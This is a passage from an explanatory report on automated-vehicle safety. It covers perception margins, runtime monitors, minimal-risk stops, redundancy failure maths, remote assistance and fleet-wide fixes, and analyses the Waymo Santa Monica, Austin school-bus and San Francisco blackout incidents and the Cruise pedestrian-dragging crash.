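One way to allow for measurement error is to add a margin to the gap. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by up to 1 m and the measured speed of the vehicle in front by up to 1 m/s. If the car assumes the less favourable value of each, it needs a measured gap of about 24 m instead of 22 m.

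*VLM-CASE* (2026) makes the margin depend on visibility. It adds to the RSS distance the term

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

where o measures how well the car can observe the road ahead, from 0 to 1, and v is its speed. The constants d₀, τ and α set the size of the margin and how quickly it grows as visibility falls. With d₀ = 2 m, τ = 0.5 s and α = 0.5, a car at 30 mph adds nothing in perfect visibility and about 4.4 m when o falls to 0.75. The design uses a vision-language model to judge the conditions, so a car that misjudges the fog will also get the wrong margin.

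Another approach is to allow only actions that are safe in every version of the scene that fits the measurements. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes PURSS, an extension of RSS that does this for all the versions within a chosen confidence level. If the true scene is among them 99% of the time, the allowed actions are safe at least 99% of the time. Testers can use the same idea to find the perception errors that matter, by comparing the actions that are safe in the car's version of the scene with those that are safe in the real one. Mistaking a bus for a truck may leave the two sets identical, but placing the bus 5 m too far away could add a dangerous action to the car's set.

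*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect. It leaves that controller unchanged and looks for corrections to the estimates it receives that keep it safe despite perception errors, for example when rain or fog makes the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead less accurate. The paper describes its guarantees as semi-formal.

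All these margins are meant for objects the car has detected inaccurately, and they protect much less against objects it has missed. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The longest gap in detection mattered much more than the rate. A few extra metres can make up for a gap of a fraction of a second, but at 30 mph the car travels 40 m during a three-second gap.

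Developers can guard against missed objects by using the separate sensing channels described earlier and letting either one stop the car. This can reduce the risk considerably, but cameras and lidar tend to miss the same objects, so developers have to measure how often the channels fail together to know how much the risk falls.

### Safe movements that lead to a dead end

A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still end up unable to complete its trip, for example by moving into a turn-only lane that leads to a closed road. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether safety checkers catch such mistakes. In a highway simulator, they gave a car checkpoints to pass, areas to avoid and a limited budget for the trip, then inserted faulty commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste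 its budget.

Their own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make a collision or a failed trip likely. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Trips completed | Forbidden areas entered |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex checker for driving safety | 44% | 31% |
| Driving-safety checker that looks ahead | 48% | 31% |
| Trip checker that sees only the present | 44% | 29% |
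| Look-ahead checker for driving safety and the trip | 73% | 15% |

The margins of error are up to nine percentage points, so the differences among the first four are too small to mean much. The driving-safety checkers flagged none of the faulty commands as threats to the trip, because they checked only for collisions and road edges. The checker limited to the present flagged some, but often too late.

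The car completed 52% of its trips when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead, with little improvement after that. Looking further ahead also reduced the monitor's interruptions from 17 per run to about five. On trips without inserted faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of good commands when looking one step ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. This irregular pattern may mean the sample was small.

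Rejecting a bad command did not always prevent failure. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs and found that the fallback, which mostly kept to the lane and slowed down, had activated in all of them. In 24, the car also violated the driving-safety limits, so those failures were more than missed destinations. A veto's usefulness is limited by the action that replaces the rejected command. The researchers introduced faults into the commands rather than the sensors, so the experiments do not show how well the monitor would work if the car misperceived the road.

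### The collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path.

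Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates, using its model of human drivers, that a fully attentive person would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy of one at 14 mph, so if these figures are right, fast braking made a large difference. Waymo does not state how far away she was when the car detected her. Its comparison also appears to assume that the human driver starts at the same speed, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph there.

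The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is asking a similar question. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a formal investigation five days after the crash, asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in the queue, but in both accounts the SUV hid the girl. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one earlier case in which a Waymo vehicle made contact with a child.

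The published speeds, 17 mph before braking and 6 mph at impact, allow a rough estimate of how slow the car needed to be to stop before reaching her. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. If the car had begun braking at the same place and rate from less than √253, or about 15.9 mph, it would have stopped in time. The speeds are rounded, and a slower car would have met her at a slightly different moment, but 15 mph would probably have been slow enough. That was the speed limit in the adjoining part of the school zone, which ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph.

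The published facts don't establish whether the car was breaking the 15 mph limit moments earlier, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was. A car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating at about 1 m/s², an ordinary rate. NHTSA has asked how Waymo's cars identify school zones and groups of children, but the public version of Waymo's reply omits the answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the planner had allowed for the queue or the school.

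The car probably braked faster than most drivers would have, but there is also a strong case that it should have slowed down beforehand. It could detect the queue before it could detect the girl, and slowing by about 2 mph would probably have prevented the impact. If she had appeared a metre closer, however, even 15 mph would have been too fast. To cover that case, a planner would have to pass every such queue more slowly still.

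## Bringing the vehicle to a safe stop

Even a cautious car sometimes cannot or should not go on. Its main computer may fail, fog may become thicker than its operational design domain (ODD) allows, or it may have just hit something. It then has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), the stable, stopped state introduced earlier.

### From trigger to restart

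ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets minimum requirements for bringing a vehicle to a safe stop at automation Levels 3 to 5. It lists three triggers: part of the driving system or the vehicle fails, the car is about to leave the conditions it is designed to drive in (its ODD), or the person in a Level 3 car does not respond to a request to take over. It does not cover how a car should detect a failure or decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible cases.

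A stop can be part of normal driving, as when a car waits out a heavy shower within its ODD. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking similarly allow a car to continue if a brief positioning error makes it appear to have left its permitted area and it then confirms that it has not.

Once the manoeuvre starts, the car selects the type of stop that best suits its remaining abilities and the traffic. It aims to stop as safely as possible, which often means slowing more gradually than it could. It may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in its lane. Collision avoidance keeps running separately, so a car that is slowing gently will still brake hard for a pedestrian.

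The European Commission asks for braking of no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car needs about 22 m and 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 mph, and about 122 m and 7.8 seconds from 70 mph. Everything the stop depends on has to keep working for at least that long.

Once stopped, the car has to stay stopped, which on a slope means applying the parking brake. Under ISO's standard, a system that has begun the manoeuvre cannot automatically return to normal driving. The EU rules let a car leave the stopped state once its self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Self-checks can show that a computer has restarted properly, but they are less convincing for functional insufficiencies, such as an inability to read a snow-covered sign, because they may not have detected the problem in the first place.

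### Types of stop

*Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, summarises the three types of manoeuvre in ISO's standard. The first part of the standard sets detailed requirements and tests for only the two simplest types.

| Type | What the car does | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering | Working brakes | May leave its lane on a bend |
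| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes and follows its lane | Steering and a way to locate the lane | Blocks the lane |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Changes lanes and stops outside the traffic | A view of the neighbouring lanes and the shoulder | Takes longest and relies most on perception |

Stopping in a straight line works only on a fairly straight road. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 mph needs 22 m to stop. If it travels straight for that distance on a bend with a radius of 100 m, it ends up about 2.5 m to the side of the curve it was following, far enough to be partly in the next lane.

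The car should normally stop on the shoulder rather than in its lane. If it loses more of its abilities on the way, it can switch to a simpler manoeuvre but should generally not switch to a more complex one.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that designers need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because systems can degrade in many ways. If every fault led to a stop in the lane, a car with one dirty sensor would block traffic and might be hit from behind. But a car with failed steering could not reach a parking bay, so that cannot be the only acceptable end state either.

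Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used this kind of hierarchy. An engineering report by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, lists five degraded states.

| State | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
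| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switch to the backup system and slow gradually, avoiding places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

### When the driving system is disabled

In all these manoeuvres, some part of the automated driving system (ADS) is still in control. If a failure disables the ADS completely, the vehicle needs a more basic function, which ISO calls a failure mitigation strategy. This vehicle function is separate from the ADS and brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. It can also act when the person in a Level 3 car has ignored a request to take over for too long. It does not search for a good place to stop, so it could leave the car in the middle of a junction.

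Even this last resort needs brakes and electrical power, and a planned stop also needs steering and computing. A driverless car therefore has backups for all four.

| Function | Possible backup | What could disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | A second brake unit with its own electronics | A leak of fluid that both units use |
| Steering | A motor with two sets of windings, each with its own controller | A jammed steering rack |
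| Power | A second battery and separate wiring | A crash that damages both supplies |
| Computing | A second computer that can follow a stopping path | The same software error in both |

The main computer can send the backup computer an updated stopping path several times a second. If the main computer fails without warning, the backup can follow the latest path.

Backups are often weaker than the parts they replace. The European Commission requires a car with damaged brakes or steering to account for its remaining performance during the manoeuvre. If the backup brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 163 m to stop from 70 mph instead of 122 m. A shoulder it could have reached with its main brakes may no longer be a safe choice.

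### Why two channels are less safe than they look

Suppose a car has two brake channels, each with a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million. But suppose that 5% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, for example because water gets into a shared connector. If p is each channel's chance of failure and β is the common-cause share, the chance of losing both channels is

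βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶.

That is 500 times higher than the first result, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. The table below applies the formula to a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| Common-cause share | Chance of losing both channels in an hour | Average time between such failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 days |
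| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 91 days |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 days |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 days |

A third channel would not help if whatever disabled the first two disabled it too. Engineers help more by removing what the channels share, for example by routing their cables through different parts of the car or using parts from different suppliers.

Stopping promptly after one channel fails protects the car only against an independent failure of the other. If the car stops within 15 seconds, the chance of such a failure in that time is about 4 in 10 million. But a shared cause may disable both channels before the car begins to brake.

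The calculation also assumes that the car detects a broken backup immediately. If the car tests its backup only once every 100 hours, the backup has, on average, about a 0.5% chance of already being broken when the main channel fails. That alone raises the combined failure rate to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, fifty times the figure for independent failures. Testing the backup brakes before every trip largely avoids this problem.

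### Stopping with failed sensors

A car with working brakes and steering can still stop in a bad place if it has lost some of its sensors. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* examines this problem for motorway driving. The Keio researchers assumed a car with one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. For each type of information the car needs to stop safely (lane markings, the road shoulder and other vehicles), they worked out what could go wrong if it became partly or wholly unavailable.

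Without its front cameras, the car cannot find the lane markings, so it should not change lanes or rely on lane keeping, and can only stop in a straight line. Without the right-hand camera, it cannot judge whether the shoulder is usable. If the lidar and a radar both fail, it cannot detect other vehicles in part of the area around it.

The researchers' strategy places a virtual object in each blind area, like the phantom obstacles that some planners place behind parked vans. If the car can no longer detect what is ahead, it assumes there is a stationary obstacle where it last detected a vehicle, or 200 m away if it had detected none. If it can no longer detect what is behind, it assumes a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. The car then chooses among seven manoeuvres, according to how soon it would hit each real or virtual object and how closely it is following the one ahead.

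They tested the strategy in three simulated scenarios.

| Sensors lost | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and front radars | Virtual obstacle 100 m ahead, real vehicle approaching from 50 m behind | Stopped 1.3 m short of the virtual obstacle |
| Lidar and rear radars | Real vehicle slowing 80 m ahead, undetected vehicle approaching fast from 50 m behind | Alternated between braking and holding its speed, and avoided a collision |
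| Lidar and left-hand radars | Car in the middle of three lanes, another vehicle behind it in the right-hand lane | Changed lanes after 7.5 and 12.1 seconds and stopped on the shoulder |

The researchers compared the strategy with a simpler one only in the second scenario, where a car that braked steadily at 4 m/s² from the start was hit from behind. That rate is within the EU's braking limit, so a stop that respects the limit can still cause a crash. The strategy's better result also depends on the driver behind. The researchers assumed this driver would notice a warning on the outside of the car and begin to brake two seconds later.

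In the first scenario, the car had to balance the risk of hitting an obstacle that might not exist against the risk of being hit by a real vehicle behind it. At first, it needed to brake at about 3.5 m/s² to stop before the virtual obstacle, including the strategy's 10% safety margin. The car held its speed three times to give the driver behind more room, but this used up stopping distance. Holding 25 m/s for one second would raise the required braking to about 4.6 m/s². The simulation also counted the car as stopped once it had slowed to 2 m/s, so the 1.3 m margin may be slightly overstated. The researchers acknowledge that braking for a virtual obstacle can expose the car to a real rear-end collision, and that this choice needs more work.

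The study covers only sensors that have failed completely, and the simulated car always has correct information about which ones have failed. A camera that has slipped in its mount would be a harder test.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman was crossing the road on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and then paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, threw her into the taxi's path, and fled.

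Exponent, which Cruise had hired to find the technical causes, reconstructed what followed.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The taxi begins to brake and steer away from an unidentified obstacle |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The taxi hits her |
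| 0.23 | | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 mph | The taxi comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) along the road at up to 7.7 mph.

The taxi had detected the collision but recorded it as a side impact. Its collision software worked out the point of impact from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. By then the woman was so low and so close that the relevant lidars could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi, although she was in front of it.

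That error determined what the taxi did next. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's cars were designed either to pull out of traffic after a collision or to stay where they were, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The side impact led to the less cautious response, a stop in the outermost lane, when the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so after stopping it drove on to find another place to stop.

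The software did not keep classifying her as a pedestrian, but that did not affect this choice, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Her legs were visible in a side camera the whole time. The system detected them briefly while she was under the taxi, but did not classify or track them.

The taxi finally stopped because her body was resisting its movement. One wheel spun, the wheels' rotations no longer matched, and the system entered a degraded state that required it to stop. It responded to an apparent problem with its own movement without recognising that a person was underneath. The law firm that investigated for Cruise reported that the company's cars could otherwise continue for up to 100 feet (30 m) while looking for a place to pull over.

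### Could the taxi have avoided her?

The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the taxi had to command braking by that moment to avoid her completely. A system that waited for her to enter the lane would have needed to react instantly. To stop in time, the taxi had to respond to the first collision, two seconds earlier. It had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross its own path. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

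Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the taxi's driving in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Koopman points out that the taxi sped up by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. A slower taxi would have had more time to respond when the prediction about the next lane proved incomplete. The criticism seems fair, but it does not establish that slowing down would have prevented the impact.

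The second movement is much less open to disagreement. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision, so this was a functional insufficiency. A second set of brakes or a backup computer would not have helped, because either could have carried out the same mistaken plan. The fallback relied on perception to locate the woman and on the map to judge the stopping place, and both were wrong.

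Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that, according to the company, would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore drive millions of miles before this weakness in its fallback became apparent.

### When to stay put after a collision

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires an automated driving system involved in a traffic accident to aim to stop the vehicle and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (Annex II, point 2.1.5). The rule did not apply in San Francisco, but the Cruise taxi did roughly what it describes. It stopped, then tried to reach what its software treated as a safer place.

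The rule does not require a car to move after it has stopped. A car that stays where it is may already be in a minimal risk condition, and other points in the same annex give the highest priority to protecting human life. But point 2.1.5 does not explicitly require a check for an injured person before the car performs the manoeuvre. It requires a check by the system or an operator only before the car resumes normal operation, and pulling over after a crash is arguably not normal operation. The definition of a minimal risk condition does not fill this gap, because it refers to the risk of a crash, not the risk of further injury to someone the car has already hit.

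Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it. It should also wait briefly for remote assistance. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi had stopped for only about a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move away so quickly.

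Waiting has risks of its own. A car that stays in a motorway lane at night may be hit at 70 mph, so it may have good reason to move if it has only brushed a barrier. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a few seconds' delay is usually much less dangerous than driving with a person underneath. If a car on such a street hits something that could be a person, it should stay put unless it has good evidence that nobody is in the way.

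That evidence should not come only from the sensors that may have misread the collision. In San Francisco, the taxi's traction control recorded wheel slip 3.8 seconds after impact, two seconds before the system commanded the final stop. If the software had treated unexpected resistance after a collision as a sign that someone might be trapped, the taxi could have begun to stop then. But it had already been moving for about two seconds, so the woman would still have been dragged some of the way.

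## Remote human help and its limits

Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi in San Francisco within seconds, but the car was already moving again. Remote assistance is better suited to problems where the car has stopped or can safely wait for an answer.

### How a request works

In early 2026, seven American companies described their remote staff in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, did so for a maker of driverless trucks. The procedures differ, but a request usually goes as follows:

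1. The car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure or a dead traffic light. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could safely continue without an answer.
2. Software passes the request to a free worker. At Waymo, that worker must have passed a test for the type of question.
3. The worker looks at the car's camera images and often at the plan it proposes. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up, while Motional's have no view of the cabin.
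4. The worker answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car let a cyclist pass before taking the suggested path.

Companies differ most in what the vehicle does while it waits for remote help. Motional's cars usually stop before they send a request. Waymo's cars keep reassessing the scene, and Waymo states in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no answer comes, for example by pulling off the freeway.

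Remote help is of little use to a car approaching a stop sign. A car at 30 mph has 3.7 seconds to correct a misread sign, and Waymo gives its average response time only as "a matter of seconds", so help may arrive too late. If the car fails to detect the sign at all, the error doesn't trigger a request for help.

### Advice and remote driving

The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines a remote intervention operator as a person outside the vehicle who may perform certain tasks when it is safe. The operator may switch the automated driving system (ADS) on or off, change the route, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also request that the stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator "shall not drive", and the ADS performs the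 driving task throughout.

Tesla goes further by letting its workers, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

Signal delay is one reason to distinguish remote advice from remote driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.1 m in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver with that delay steers by an outdated image. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no. But a one-word answer can set the car in motion, so advice also needs safeguards.

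### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per worker and 34 rides per worker each hour. Both are rough averages, since some cars are always parked and some workers specialise in emergencies. The figures date from February, when Waymo served six US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts the number of cities at 15 by August.

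*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the seven companies. Average one-way signal delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. These delays exclude the time a worker needs to understand the scene and reply, which is usually much longer.

None of the companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but the total number of interactions can't be worked out from these percentages. Waymo also treats its ratio of workers to vehicles as confidential. Without knowing the number of requests, outsiders cannot tell how close a team is to its limit.

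### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of a car that behaved correctly until it received help. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

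The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed illegally, one of them behind the Waymo, but nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the preliminary account does not explain the worker's answer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Markey's office asks whether signal delay or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. Neither seems likely, because a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide stop arms that were out before and after the question, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines.

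All seven companies say their cars reject dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts that claim after this event. The check can work well when a remote worker suggests a path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way. It works less well when the worker answers a question of fact, because the car was already unsure of the answer.

Suppose the car put the chance of active signals at 90%, and workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

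(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

By the rule used earlier for alarms, the car should stay stopped if passing a loading school bus is more than about five times as bad as waiting needlessly, which it surely is. A safer design would let one worker's answer keep the car stopped but require a second worker, or clear evidence from the car's own cameras, before it moves. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, so it knew these encounters were a weak point.

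### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

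Two filings with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), show how the problem developed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
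| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

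The company's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

### Why the queue grew

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m. Six workers could have kept up with that average even if every crossing had needed a 30-second check, but requests that arrived together caused the trouble.

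Suppose 20 workers answer questions about signals and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 40 answers a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests a minute arrive at random from several cities. About half the workers are free at any moment, and fewer than one request in 200 has to wait.

In this example, a blackout hits a city where 600 of a fleet's automated cars are driving, and each car needs a remote check after every 10 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the cars would send 60 requests a minute, but the remote team can answer only 40. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 200 cars are standing still and the other 400 are driving and sending 40 requests a minute.

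When the team is fully busy, the time from request to answer is

t = N/C − T

where N is the number of cars, C the number of answers per minute and T the driving time between requests. Here, t is 600/40 − 10, or 5 minutes. The table shows how the result changes.

| Situation | Time to an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 20 scattered requests a minute | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Blackout, a request every 10 minutes of driving | 5 minutes | 200 |
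| Blackout, a request every 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Blackout, a request every 10 minutes, but each answer takes a minute | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Blackout, a request every 10 minutes, twice as many workers | About 30 seconds | About 30 |
| Blackout, a request every 5 minutes, twice as many workers | 2.5 minutes | 200 |
| Blackout, a request every 100 minutes, original team | 30 seconds | 3 |

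Traffic jams can lengthen the queue, because a worker takes longer to judge a crowded junction. Doubling the time per answer raises the wait from 5 minutes to 20. The order of the answers also matters. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the last one first doesn't let any of them move. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and warns that poor management of requests can cause "spiraling delays".

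Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent, how many workers could answer them or how long each answer took. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company had too few workers or its cars sent too many requests.

### What the company changed

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross intersections with dark signals while sending fewer questions. This change, shown in the last row of the table, helps more than doubling the staff would. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner.

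At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for surges. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company described a triage system for urgent problems but would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Another option is to have fewer cars on the road. Zoox monitors the workload of its remote staff and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff are too busy. Suspending the service after a queue has formed works more slowly. When Waymo suspended its service, it let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot may have had more dark signals to cross. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

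### When human help is a safeguard

Remote staff can do things that a car cannot. The NTSB reports that after the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, a Waymo worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote help is most useful when requests are rare and unrelated and the car is already in a safe place.

A power cut removes those conditions together. The same fire darkened the signals, multiplied the requests and disrupted Waymo's depots. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests rather than to lost connections, but an earthquake could cut off both power and connections. The cars might then receive neither answers nor the message that marks the region as blacked out. Extra workers would not prevent this common-cause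 failure.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars appeared to reflect an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is a fair description of the staffing, but the software's design also made the cars wait at junctions for an answer. Smith extends his argument about Level 4 to the wait for help, saying that a system is arguably only Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

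By that standard, remote help makes a car safer only if the car can also operate safely without it. For example, a car that has waited 30 seconds for help at a dark traffic signal could treat the junction as a four-way stop if its sensors show a clear junction, or pull over before the junction if they do not.

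## Fixing a fault across the whole fleet

A remote worker can help one car out of a bad situation, but if every car in a fleet would make the same mistake, the company has to change the cars' shared software, which takes weeks. The process usually starts when the company's monitoring detects an incident or when a passenger, the police or a news crew notices one. Engineers look for the cause in the car's recordings, write a change, test it and send it to the fleet in stages. Afterwards, somebody has to check that the behaviour has stopped.

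Until the fix arrives, the fleet keeps repeating the mistake. The expected number of incidents is

N = r × M × T

where r is the number of incidents per mile, M the miles the fleet drives each week and T the number of weeks the fault lasts. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a fault that shows itself once in a million miles causes 16 incidents in eight weeks. A fleet five times as large would have 80, unless the company fixed the fault in 11 days. The larger fleet would encounter the fault sooner, but engineers would still need as long to find the cause and test a change.

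### Why a software update counts as a recall

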